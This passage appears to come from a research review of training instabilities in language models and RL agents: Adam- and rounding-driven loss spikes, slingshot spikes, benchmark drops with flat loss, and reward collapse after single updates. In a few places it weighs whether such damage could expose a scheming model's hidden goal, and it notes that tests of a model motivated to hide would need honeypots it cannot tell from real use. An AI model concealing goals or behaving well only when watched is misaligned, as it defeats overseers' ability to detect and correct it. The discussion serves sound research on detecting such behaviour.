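The multipliers did not prevent a slower kind of failure. Chen and colleagues trained models with 404 million weights on 96 billion tokens, about twelve times what a common rule recommends for that size. Two runs with different learning rates had nearly the same loss for most of training, but then the loss in the run with the higher rate began to rise and never recovered. Chen and colleagues call this a time-bomb spike and trace it to the layer that scores every token in the vocabulary.

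The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same number c to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(c), so the factor cancels. Scores of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, and so do scores of −1,025 and −1,024. In exact arithmetic, the scores can therefore drift together by any amount without affecting the predictions.

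Adam causes such a drift. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. These gradients always add up to zero, so plain gradient descent on the last layer leaves the average of its token weights unchanged. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is correct. The gradients are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If Adam divides them by recent typical sizes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, they become −1, 1 and 2, which add up to 2, so the update lowers the average score. Rare tokens usually have small gradients, so Adam enlarges their updates the most, and the imbalance can build up over many steps.

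The drift becomes harmful because computers store numbers with limited precision. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in language-model training, neighbouring numbers are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048. Scores of −1,025 and −1,024 both round to −1,024, so the two tokens each get a probability of 0.5. If the second token is correct, its loss rises from 0.31 to 0.69. Later calculations can't recover the difference between the original scores.

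To test whether rounding causes the failures, Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million weights on 16 billion tokens and varied only the precision of the last layer. The table gives the number of failed runs. A dash means they report no runs.

| Last layer | η = 0.001 | η = 0.003 | η = 0.01 | η = 0.03 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit throughout | – | – | – | – | 0 of 5 |
| 16-bit calculation, 32-bit stored weights | – | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
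| 16-bit throughout | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The scores also grew in the 32-bit runs, but training stayed stable. This is strong evidence that, in these models, the growth destabilizes training through rounding errors.

Computing the last layer in 32 bits is slow because it is one of the largest calculations in the model. Chen and colleagues propose a faster fix, training that layer with momentum SGD and the rest with AdamW. Momentum SGD doesn't rescale each weight separately, so the gradients still add up to zero. This prevented the late failures and also worked in the setting that produces fast spikes. There, with 404 million weights and learning rates from 0.175 to 0.3, every AdamW run ended with a loss of 11 or more, while the runs with the new last-layer optimizer all ended near 3.17. A momentum of 0.99 worked better than the usual 0.9, probably because most tokens'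 updates are too small at 0.9 without Adam's rescaling.

In a single comparison at 1.4 billion weights, again in the fast-spike setting, the fix gave a lower training loss than plain AdamW. But the smallest models learned noticeably less well with it when the last layer was 16-bit throughout. Two older remedies also prevented the late failures in those models, and both kept the rounding error small. One adds a penalty that keeps the scores from growing, and the other subtracts the average of the token weights after each step.

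It is less clear how often this happens outside these experiments. Chen and colleagues used unusually high learning rates and acknowledge that natural spikes in larger models may differ. The software may also matter. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce a similar downward drift of the scores reported in an earlier paper. They suspect that the drift depends on running JAX and Flax, Google's machine-learning software, on Google's chips. Chen and colleagues also used JAX and Flax, but ran the 404-million-weight models in the late-failure experiments on NVIDIA chips.

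### Slingshot spikes in grokking experiments

Rounding also explains the repeated spikes in some grokking experiments, where the loss sits near zero for a long time, jumps, falls back and later jumps again. Thilak and colleagues described this pattern in 2022 and called it the slingshot mechanism. They noticed that test accuracy often improved at the jumps, which made the pattern look like a promising example of a setback leading to a better solution.

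These spikes occur when the network has memorized its training examples and is extremely confident about them. If m measures how far the correct answer's score is above the others, the loss is ln(1 + exp(−m)). In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + exp(−m) rounds to exactly 1 once m exceeds about 16.6. The gradient on the correct score then becomes exactly zero, but the tiny gradients on the wrong scores remain nonzero. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) showed that this rounding error can stop a network from grokking, and that avoiding it lets networks grok on the usual tasks without extra regularization.

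Liu and colleagues link the spikes to the same error. While nearly all examples are above the limit, the gradients almost vanish and Adam's v shrinks. The leftover gradients on the wrong scores distort the network until a few examples fall back below the limit. When their gradients reappear, Adam divides them by a √v that is still tiny. In one experiment, typical updates to the last layer jumped from about 0.00001 to 0.0004, and the network's predictions became almost random.

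When Liu and colleagues calculated only the loss in 64-bit precision and left the weights in 32-bit, the spikes disappeared. In a narrow network that had both early and late spikes, 64-bit training removed only the late ones. The early ones came from the edge of stability, which doesn't depend on rounding.

The spikes are unnecessary for the improvement, at least on the tasks where researchers have compared training with and without them. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) rewrites the loss calculation so that the gradient no longer rounds to zero. On addition with remainders, with weight decay, all five corrected runs learned the general rule faster and reached 100 percent test accuracy, compared with an average of 94 percent for the standard calculation. On a harder task without weight decay, a single slingshot spike cut test accuracy from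 61 to 23 percent, while the corrected run rose smoothly to 85 percent. Where slingshots do seem to help, Barron and colleagues argue that each spike enlarges the weights, which makes later steps relatively smaller. A planned reduction in the learning rate could have the same effect.

This comparison of training with and without the setbacks is useful evidence about reachability. Watching what follows a spike gives much weaker evidence. In a small Transformer, Bai and colleagues saw some spikes after which the test loss fell quickly, and others after which it stopped improving or never recovered. The same kind of instability came before all of them, and nobody knows what decides the outcome. The good outcomes also don't show that training needed a spike to reach them.

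Slingshots probably explain few spikes in language models. Liu and colleagues found no slingshots when they trained a GPT model with 110 million weights, although about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each batch had a loss of exactly zero. The other tokens kept the gradients, and therefore v, from vanishing. Chen and colleagues also tried the corrected loss on their late failures. With the last layer in 16 bits throughout, all five runs still failed, though later than before, so the two problems are related but separate.

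### Why the behaviour counts as damage

Spikes with these causes are faults of the optimizer and the arithmetic. Changing β₂, the last layer's precision or the formula for the loss can prevent them without changing the data or the task. What the model has learned affects when they happen, since v shrinks when some layers have little left to learn. But the spikes don't require the model to have a hidden goal, or depend on what such a goal would be.

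A fault could still reveal a goal by accident if it broke the reasoning that makes Carlsmith's schemer behave well but left the goal intact. The updates in these experiments give little reason to expect such selective damage. At a slingshot spike, many weights in the last layer move by about the same distance in either direction, whatever their function. Adam's delay can affect whole blocks of the network, and rounding obscures the differences between any tokens with similar scores.

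The predictions seem to result from this kind of damage. In the "Commandible" example, the scores had a standard deviation of 122, compared with about 7 after the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma. The five highest-scoring tokens were all word fragments, such as "ments" and "ive". The model still predicted plausible continuations of a word, but with absurdly high confidence. That confidence appeared with the spike, so it fails the test of having existed before the disturbance.

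Chen and colleagues measured rounding errors directly by recalculating the last layer in 32 bits from the same internal signals. If a saved model's strange behavior disappears in the recalculation, it came from rounding and isn't stored in the weights. If it remains, it could still be damage from earlier bad updates, so researchers would also have to look for it in checkpoints from before the failure.

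### Causes still unknown

Farid lists several other proposed causes of loss spikes in large training runs, including runaway attention scores and attention that collapses onto a few tokens. It remains open whether these spikes are catapults, crossings of a stability threshold or escapes from one low-loss region to another. The last possibility matters most for reachability because an escape might cross a loss barrier.

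Even in small models, the explanation of fast spikes is incomplete. Chen and colleagues can trigger the spikes, and can suppress them with trainable multipliers or a different last-layer optimizer, but they trace the underlying weakness only as far as "the parameters and/or optimizer state". Bai and colleagues can't cleanly separate the effects of Adam's delay and changes in the loss surface, and their curvature measurements take a very large amount of computation in models with many more than 200 million weights.

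The 375-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* is far larger. Its repeated spikes near step 199,540 could have come from the weights or from Adam's running averages. Researchers could restart from the bad checkpoint with a lower β₂, and again with a 32-bit last layer. If neither change stopped the spike, the two causes they understand best would be much less likely.

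## Test scores that fall while the loss does not

A model can become much worse at something, or start doing it differently, while its loss looks normal. These changes are harder to notice than loss spikes. This happened to two of the K2-Horizon models, and experiments on small models show that it can happen even if the training loss never rises.

### Sudden drops in K2-Horizon

After pretraining, the K2 Team trained most of its models in four further stages, called mid-training, and tested them at regular intervals. *K2-Horizon* reports that 20,000 steps into the first stage, the 3.7-billion-parameter model's score fell by about 28 points on MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions) and about 15 points on GSM8K (school maths problems). The loss didn't spike, and at the next checkpoint the team tested, both scores were higher than before the drop. The 375-billion-parameter model had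 similar brief drops in the fourth stage, on reasoning tasks (BBH) and short programming problems (MBPP), again with no noticeable change in the loss.

Scores always vary somewhat between checkpoints. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tested seven language models with 150 million to 13 billion weights. The models' answers to many questions kept switching between right and wrong well beyond early training, and larger models weren't reliably steadier. Over the last fifth of the largest model's checkpoints, the scores in eight task categories had standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.9 points. These were different models and tests, but a drop of 28 points is almost ten times the largest of those deviations.

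The learning rate doesn't explain the drops well either. When the smaller model's scores fell, its learning rate was still about 70 percent of its peak, so sampling noise could have moved the weights a lot. But the larger model's scores fell when its learning rate was only 10 percent of its peak.

### Answer format and other possible causes

*K2-Horizon* gives no cause. The model may still have solved the problems but presented its answers in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise. This is more likely because the prompts contained no worked examples to show the model how to answer.

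Such failures can greatly lower a score. *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion weights that often reasoned its way to the right answer but scored 0 out of 200, mainly because it left out the required answer line. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a model scored 0.0 percent on a cybersecurity test when the software stopped it at its first line break, and 85.9 percent without that rule. MBPP has a similar weakness, since its prompts don't give the function names that its tests expect. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), giving one model the names raised the share of problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts from 12 to 79 percent.

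The K2 Team used the same testing software throughout, so this explanation holds only if the model's way of answering changed for a while. That is plausible in mid-training, because the data mix reasoning, instructions and records of agents at work, which call for different kinds of answers.

The fast recovery also suggests that the knowledge was still there. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reviews earlier cases in which language models regained lost abilities after a change of prompt or a few old examples. By contrast, *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) reports that, for a Polish model, falling scores usually pointed to problems in the data and seldom recovered.

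A fault in saving or loading the tested copy of the model could also explain the drop. It would lower the scores without affecting the loss, because training continues from the weights in memory. However, a damaged copy would probably do worse on every test, and *K2-Horizon* mentions no drop on MBPP for the smaller model, although the team tracked that score too.

If the team kept a copy of the model from step 20,000, researchers could read its answers, score them with a more tolerant program, and add worked examples to the prompt. Until someone does this, the drops don't count as exposure, because the scores don't show what the model did instead.

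### A reversal on one token in 100,000

Suppose a behaviour depends on one token in 100,000, such as the token that starts the final answer in a particular format. The model first gives the right token a probability of 0.99 and a wrong one 0.01, and then the two probabilities swap. The behaviour has reversed completely. The loss on that token rises from 0.01 to 4.61, so the average loss rises by

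4.6 / 100,000 = 0.000046

In the pretraining of the 375-billion-parameter model, the loss typically fluctuated by about 0.012 from step to step, which is 260 times as much. Averaging over many steps would reduce this noise. But if the fluctuations were independent and nothing else changed, detecting a clear difference (two standard errors) would take about 550,000 steps on each side of the reversal, more than the 450,000 steps in the model's whole pretraining.

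Measuring the loss on one fixed set of text would remove the noise from batch difficulty, but improvement on other tokens could still hide the reversal. In the second phase of pretraining, the loss fell from 1.01 at step 50,000 to 0.98 at the end, 190,000 steps later. At that rate, ordinary progress makes up for the reversal in about 300 steps. If the loss on the rare token rose evenly over 1,000 steps, the average could therefore fall at every step while one of the model's behaviours turned into its opposite.

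A direct test would easily show the change. A batch of 33.5 million tokens contains about 335 of the relevant ones, and the average loss on those alone would rise from 0.01 to 4.6. If the model had to choose between the two tokens, its answers would go from nearly all right to nearly all wrong.

### Rules that a model learns and then drops

Training would normally push against such a reversal because it raises the loss on the rare token, but the reversal can still happen if the same change to the weights helps with something more common. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) found an example in a language model with 11.5 million weights that they trained on web text. One test item required the model to prefer "she" to "he" after "Sue cried because". The model did this on 94 percent of such items by step 925 but almost never by step 3,500, and the change was not visible in the loss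 curve.

The data still contained evidence for the rule, and the model could still continue such sentences, since it handled "Tom cried because" perfectly. It had started to favor "he" because "he" is more common in the corpus than "she". In the two runs where the measurement was reliable, the model's overall preference between the two pronouns changed sign within 100 steps of the collapse.

The rule survived in all nine runs when Li and Sreedhar trained the same network on simple children's stories, where it comes up often. Reversing the pronouns after girls' names in those stories destroyed it. But adding many more supporting sentences, with different names, to the web text didn't bring the rule back, so frequency can't be the whole explanation. The rule also appeared and then collapsed in the smaller models of Pythia, a family of public language models with many saved checkpoints, but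 this didn't happen at 410 million weights. Large models may therefore not lose this rule.

A model can also get worse at a task temporarily while its loss falls steadily. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tests the 160-million-weight Pythia model on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". For a while the model did worse than chance, systematically preferring the wrong name, and then it recovered. Its loss on a fixed sample of text fell at every checkpoint examined over this period, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

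Larger models can also get worse at some tasks as training continues. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) tested the Pythia models on twelve tasks on which other language models had done worse as they got larger. With more training, the 12-billion-parameter model got worse on eight of them. One task asks for a famous quotation with a changed ending, so that "Absence makes the heart grow" should end in "heavy". A model that has learned the quotation better is more likely to write "fonder". Training rewards that continuation in ordinary text, so the loss need not rise as the model gets worse at following the instruction.

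### Two strategies with the same training loss

Sometimes a change in behaviour has no effect on the training loss, because the old and new strategies give the same answers on the training data. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) set up such a case with pictures of handwritten characters. Each training sequence showed eight pictures with their labels and then asked for the label of a ninth. The model could find a matching picture in the sequence and copy its label, which is called in-context learning. Since each character always had the same label, the model could also memorize the labels in its weights.

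To tell these strategies apart, the researchers gave the model sequences in which two characters were randomly labeled 0 and 1. Memorized labels don't help with these sequences, so accuracy above 50 percent must come from using the context. Accuracy rose early in training and later fell as the model lost the ability to use the context, while the training loss kept decreasing. An earlier study with the same setup had stopped training after 500,000 steps, before the decline. A penalty on large weights seemed to preserve the ability.

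Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the effect in a two-layer network and used a sharper test. They swapped the labels of the two characters in the sequence, so that copying a label from the context gave a different answer from recalling it from training. The model at first gave the label from the context and eventually always gave the remembered one, though it still needed that label to appear somewhere in the sequence. The second layer hardly changed during the switch, but the first layer stopped linking each label to the picture before it. In-context learning persisted when the matching picture in the context was identical to the one the model had to label.

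These networks' situation resembles that of the agent that has seen coins only at the right-hand edge of each level, although the networks had no goals to hide. If the agent switched from heading for the coin to heading for the edge, its performance in training would not change, but moving the coin would reveal the switch immediately.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain mathematically why a general ability may come first and then fade. Their model has to infer a hidden list of d numbers, β, from L noisy examples and use it to make a prediction. It trains on a limited set of such lists, so the best strategy on the training data is to work out which one of them it is facing. Simple models learn the simplest parts of this strategy first. With those parts alone, the model's estimate of β is on average roughly

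μ + (L / (L + d + 1))(β − μ)

where μ is the average of the training lists. With 16 examples and 8 numbers, the estimate covers 64 percent of the distance from μ to the true list, whether or not that list was in the training set. The more complicated parts, which come later, pull the estimate toward the nearest training list. The error on familiar lists therefore falls all the way, while the error on new ones falls and then rises. In this account, the general ability is just a half-finished version of memorization.

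The theory applies to models with fixed internal features, which ordinary networks don't have, so Turnbull and Simon also trained 12-layer transformers on 256 lists. When they chose the lists to remove a statistic that the theory links to memorization, the transformers handled new lists well throughout training. They haven't shown that the same explanation holds for natural language.

Real language models may also lose some in-context ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that in the 70-million-weight Pythia model, a measure of how strongly the network attends to earlier occurrences of the current token fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training.

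### Splitting the loss to find hidden changes

All of these tests required knowing in advance what to look for. A more general approach is to split the loss into smaller parts until the changes become visible. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracks individual answer tokens in a synthetic task and finds that the loss on each typically drops in one sudden step. The average loss looks smooth because the steps happen at different times.

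Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, divide the loss by direction in weight space as well as by example. They first collect the directions in which the loss curves most at various points in training. For each example and each direction b, they then estimate how much the movement along b changed the loss on that example:

change ≈ (b · ∇ℓ)(b · Δw) + a correction for curvature

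Here ℓ is the loss on the example and Δw is the change in the weights between two checkpoints. Adding up these changes gives a curve for each example and direction. An algorithm then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes.

They tried this on a three-layer network that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1, and the researchers wanted to see whether the method would find these cases without labels marking them. When they grouped the ordinary loss curves, carries made up at most 51 percent of any group. When they grouped the split curves, carries made up 97 percent of one group. The average loss levelled off around step 1,000, but 36 percent of the groups changed most sharply after that. In a small model of English, some groups corresponded to points of grammar, and a few pairs moved in opposite directions, like the pictures with and without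 planes in the image classifier.

The method is designed to find improvements, though. The researchers dropped every direction along which the average loss rose, to exclude oscillation. For each remaining direction, they also dropped the tokens whose loss along it rose, which removed an average of 6,656 out of 12,600 tokens in the English model. A search for hidden setbacks would need to keep those tokens. In large models, it would also need frequent checkpoints and a way to choose directions with less computation. Kangaslahti and colleagues saved measurements every 20 steps in the addition experiment, much more often than the K2 Team saved checkpoints.

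### Watching behaviour as well as the loss

The argument about hidden goals may be right that no stage stands out as a failure on the training data, even if the model changes drastically along the way, as the in-context learners did. But testing the model's behaviour during training can reveal changes that a monotone loss doesn't show.

But testing has to be frequent. The largest K2-Horizon drop appeared at only one tested checkpoint, so the team would have had an even chance of missing it by testing every second one. Some damage doesn't appear in tests of the current model. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes earlier work in which longer pretraining kept lowering the loss but made models worse after the later training that turns them into assistants.

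The tests described here also worked on models that had no reason to hide anything. To work on a model that had such a reason, the tests would have to be honeypots that the model couldn't distinguish from real use.

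## Simulated robots and game players whose reward collapses after one update

In pretraining, researchers can track a language model's progress by its average loss on a fixed body of text. Reinforcement learning has no equivalent measure, because updating the policy also changes the situations the agent encounters. Researchers instead judge progress by the return, the total reward in an episode, which they can only estimate by running the agent. In simulated robots, the return can drop by more than half after one ordinary update. In the cases researchers have examined closely, the robot's gait was already close to failing before the update.

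### How the surrogate can rise while the return falls

Many algorithms score each action by its advantage, which is how much more reward it leads to than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, start from an identity by Kakade and Langford that gives the exact effect of changing the policy:

new return = old return + Σₛ ρ_new(s) Σₐ π_new(a|s) A(s, a)

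Here A(s, a) is the advantage of action a in state s under the old policy, π_new(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes that action, and ρ_new(s) is how often the new policy visits the state, with later visits counting for less. Nobody knows ρ_new before running the new policy, so algorithms use the old policy's visit frequencies instead. This substitution gives the surrogate objective, L, which the updates are designed to increase.

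A made-up game shows how one update can make reward collapse. The agent can stop at once for a reward of 1 or walk on to a ledge, where a careful step earns 2 and a jump earns nothing. Under the old policy, reaching the ledge earns 1.8 on average, so an update makes the agent walk on more often. The same weights control both choices, and the update also happens to make the agent less careful on the ledge.

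| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of walking on | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability of a careful step on the ledge | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Return according to the surrogate | 1.08 | 1.62 |
| Actual return | 1.08 | 0.82 |

The surrogate counts the damage on the ledge as if the agent still went there 10 percent of the time.

The surrogate also restarts from zero with each batch of data, because a policy's average advantage over itself is always zero. So plotting it over a whole run can't show progress the way a loss curve does.

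### The guarantee and the step size it requires

For very small changes to the policy, the surrogate and the return agree, so a small enough step that raises one also raises the other. Kakade and Langford worked out how small for policies that mix a little of a new policy into the old one. Schulman and colleagues extended the result to any policy that chooses its actions with some randomness:

new return ≥ L(new) − 4εγα² / (1 − γ)²

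The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, ε is the size of the largest advantage, and α is the largest share of probability that the update moves between actions in any one state. The right-hand side equals the old return when the new policy is the same as the old one. An algorithm that knows the advantages exactly and maximizes the right-hand side at every update therefore never lowers the return.

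This guarantee requires tiny steps. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 39,600εα². The surrogate can rise by at most 2εα/(1 − γ), or 200εα, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if α is below about 0.005. This means the update can move no more than about half a percent of the action probability in any state.

Schulman and colleagues' practical algorithm, TRPO, instead limits the average change in the policy over the states visited and estimates everything from samples. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) points out that the theory favours the smallest step, while the algorithm takes the largest one allowed. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves a weaker result for updates of this type, a limit on how much worse one update can make the policy.

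PPO, the most widely used successor, is simpler still. For each sampled action, it divides the new probability by the old one, and it stops rewarding further change once this ratio leaves a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. Outside the band the gradient vanishes, so if an update overshoots, nothing pulls the ratio back. *PPO in the Fisher-Rao geometry* (2025) notes that PPO's objective is not in general a lower bound on the return, so the proof for trust regions doesn't apply to it. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) agrees that a step can go arbitrarily far outside the band, but adds that a more abstract theory, mirror learning, guarantees steady improvement for an idealized version of PPO. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) gives a newer convergence proof but still calls the theory of PPO largely open. Recent work on training language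 models, such as *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), still starts from the trust-region bound.

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid with about 2,000 state-action pairs per gradient estimate, a standard amount, and compared these estimates with a gradient from ten million pairs. The match was poor, sometimes no better than chance or even negative, and it got worse as training went on, yet the agents kept improving. Later in training, steps that raised the surrogate objective often lowered the return. With far more data, TRPO's steps agreed much better with the return, but PPO's still lowered it. So sampling noise of the kind that affects language-model pretraining can't fully explain these drops.

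### Real drops and unlucky episodes

A dip in a reward curve may also be just a few bad episodes. Suppose a walking robot scores 3,000 in 90 percent of episodes and 500 in the rest, when it falls over. Its true average is 2,750, and the standard deviation of a single episode is 2,500 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 750. The standard error of an average over n episodes is 750/√n, which is 237 for ten episodes and 34 for 500.

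If someone tests this robot twice without changing it, using ten episodes each time, the second average will be at least 500 points lower than the first about one time in eight. With 500 episodes per test, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 47 points, so a drop of 500 would almost certainly mean that the robot had become worse.

Averaging over training episodes can hide real drops too. If a curve shows the mean reward over the last 50 episodes and the robot falls in five in a row, the curve may dip only from 3,000 to 2,750. By then the policy may have recovered.

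Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, avoided both problems by testing every policy PPO produced on 500 episodes, always from the same starting states. They ran seven control tasks 30 times each. They measured degradation as the gap in return between the best policy so far and the current one, divided by the gap between the best and the run's average. If the best return is 3,000, the average is 2,000 and the current policy scores 2,560, the degradation is 440/1,000 = 0.44. The median was 0.02 for a simulated lunar lander, 0.23 for a one-legged hopper and 0.44 for a two-legged walker. So the drops are real, and large on some tasks. The usual curve from training episodes was smoother than the true one, often rose when it shouldn't have, and showed drops late or made them look much smaller.

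Testing on fewer episodes is good enough for some tasks. Five episodes ranked the hopper's policies in nearly the same order as 500 did (a correlation of 0.98), but the match was weaker for the lander (0.84).

### One update away from a fall

In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) removed episode noise by always starting the robot from the same position, using a simulator with no randomness, and having the policy always choose the same action in the same state. They took 600 policies from three algorithms (TD3, SAC and PPO), saved at ten points in each training run. They made 1,000 copies of each policy, updated each copy once on a different batch of data, and ran it for 1,000 time steps.

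The return landscape is the mapping from a network's weights to its return. Some policies sat in smooth parts of it, where every update left the return about the same. Others sat in "noisy neighbourhoods", where up to roughly 10 percent of updates cut the return to less than half its most common value. Policies with the same average return could differ greatly in how often an update caused such a drop. In one pair of hoppers, the policy in the noisy neighbourhood moved with a curved gait that was sometimes faster but unstable, while the other hopped upright and could be slower.

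Rahn and colleagues compared successful and failing copies of the same TD3 policies. In nearly every pair, both copies collected reward at almost exactly the same rate until the failing one made a sudden misstep. The two-legged walker fell, which ended the episode. The "half-cheetah", a running robot whose episodes don't end early, got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered and resumed running. The failing policies kept most of their skill, but one wrong movement at a bad moment was enough to lose most of the reward.

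Ilyas and colleagues had found that the return changes smoothly with the weights when averaged over enough episodes. This probably doesn't contradict the newer result, because their policies chose actions partly at random, and averaging over many such episodes smooths out the abrupt changes in return that appear in a single fixed run.

The fragility doesn't come only from reinforcement learning. When Rahn and colleagues used supervised learning to train new networks to imitate the TD3 policies, the imitators were on average about as prone as the originals to collapse after another update.

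How much a network's weights can change before it fails depends on the training method. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures this by randomly changing the weights of networks that had solved a task. Networks trained with evolution strategies, which test many randomly altered copies and move toward the better ones, tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO-trained networks did, depending on the measure. That makes sense, because evolution strategies favor weights whose altered copies also do well.

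In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) looked for the cause in PPO's critic, a second network that predicts returns, which PPO uses to calculate advantages. They suggest that updates become erratic when the critic's predictions don't follow changes in the actual return. They replaced the critic with one that predicts a whole distribution of returns, and lowered the advantage wherever that distribution had unusually heavy tails. The last two columns give the standard deviation of the return after one update.

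| Robot | Correlation between critic and return | Ordinary PPO | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.49 | 106 | 77 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.74 | 265 | 413 |
| Hopper | 0.50 | 234 | 58 |
| Walker | 0.20 | 799 | 196 |

The walker and the half-cheetah fit the explanation well, since the penalty helped a lot where the critic was worst and did harm where it was best. But the ant's critic was also mediocre and its returns varied least, so results from four robots with different reward scales can't establish whether the explanation is right.

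### Preferred actions that keep changing

Game-playing agents often estimate the value of every action and pick the highest. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often the preferred action changes in two such agents, DoubleDQN and R2D2, on 15 Atari games. After a single update, it changed in about 9 percent of states for DoubleDQN and about 6 percent for R2D2. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10 percent of states, and the median guess was 1,000. Over a full run of ten million updates, the preferred action changes about a million times per state.

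In Pong, each update still changed the agent's chosen action in about 5 percent of states even after its play had stopped improving and was arguably perfect. Kakade and Langford's identity explains how this is possible. If an update switches the action at 100 of the 1,000 steps in an episode, and each new action is worse by 0.01, the return drops by 1. A single switch when a robot is about to fall might lower the return by 2,000. The effect depends on how much the choice of action matters in the affected states, and an update can most easily reverse the ranking of two actions when their values are close. In line with this, Schaul and colleagues found fewer changes with an algorithm that widens the gaps between action values.

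They ruled out several other causes. The churn continued when they held the data constant, and when they held the network's learning targets constant. It dropped sharply only when they froze most of the network so that the rest could learn just a linear function. They attribute the churn to noisy updates to a deep network, which affect all states at once, including those not in the batch. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) extends this by analyzing how unintended changes in the value estimates and in the policy reinforce each other and bias later updates.

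Some of the churn is useful because it makes the agent try different things. Removing the random actions that DoubleDQN normally takes 1 percent of the time did little harm in many games. But when Schaul and colleagues also made the agent act with a copy of the network that they refreshed only every 120,000 frames, performance collapsed in most games. Refreshing the copy about every 1,000 updates gave most of the benefit, so agents churn much more than exploration requires.

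### Drops that last, and drops that training could avoid

In reinforcement learning, a bad update can keep the agent from collecting the data that would correct it, whereas in pretraining the next batch of text is the same whatever the update did. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes this problem in a small maze of four rooms. PPO's critic produced wrong value estimates for regions the agent rarely visited, and around iteration 80 the agent lost skills it had learned there. It then avoided those regions and never gathered the experience needed to fix the estimates. An algorithm that waited for the value estimates to settle before changing the policy found the best solution.

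*Zero Collapse* (2026) studies a similar trap in tasks where the reward drops abruptly at some boundary. One update can move the policy across it into a region where nearly every attempt earns the same reward, so the samples no longer indicate how to improve the policy. Limiting the size of each update kept the return high for 1,000 rounds of training in every run at the settings tested. In *Cliff Diving* (2022), Sullivan, Terry and colleagues had found such cliffs in many popular environments by following the gradient until the return suddenly dropped. Updates from an older algorithm, A2C, often went over these cliffs, while PPO's tended not to, so PPO's clipping helps in practice even without the guarantee.

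These drops don't seem necessary for reaching a good policy. Rahn and colleagues blended the weights of policies from the same run in varying proportions and almost never found a collapse in return between them, even when 100,000 or more updates separated the two. They did find wide regions of low return between policies from different runs. So a run usually seems to stay within one connected region of good policies, and its temporary drops don't seem to move it into another. Rahn and colleagues leave open whether policies separated by regions of low return behave very differently.

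They also tried rejecting any update that worsened the lower tail of returns in a policy's neighbourhood. After forty updates, the policies were less prone to collapse than with ordinary TD3. *Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling* (2025) tests each update before accepting, rejecting or blending it, and mostly matches or improves the final return. Training with fewer setbacks can therefore produce a policy that performs at least as well and has a steadier gait.

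The main reason for caution here is that a policy that does worse for a while may explore states that a steadily improving one would never see, and what it learns there can change where training ends up. The Atari results show that rapid policy changes can have this effect, but they don't show that the return has to fall for it to happen.

### What the robots were doing when they failed

The evidence suggests that the robots' skill was fragile. The failing copies moved like the successful ones until the misstep, so they had not switched to another way of moving. They weren't exploring either, because the researchers had turned off random actions for these tests. The weakness was there before the update, but a good average return had hidden it. The collapse therefore exposed a flaw in a skill, but it is not evidence about what the agent is trying to achieve.

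The method is more promising than this result. By making many updated copies of one checkpoint, researchers can check whether the same odd behaviour keeps appearing after different disturbances. They can also keep the copies for study, so they don't have to catch a dip while it lasts. But running 1,000 copies for 1,000 time steps each takes a million steps per checkpoint, as many as a whole TD3 training run in these experiments, and Jabs and colleagues warn that the method quickly becomes impractical for long or complex tasks. Rahn and colleagues compared only one failing copy with one successful copy for each policy they examined this way, so it is unknown whether all the failing copies of a policy fail in the same way.

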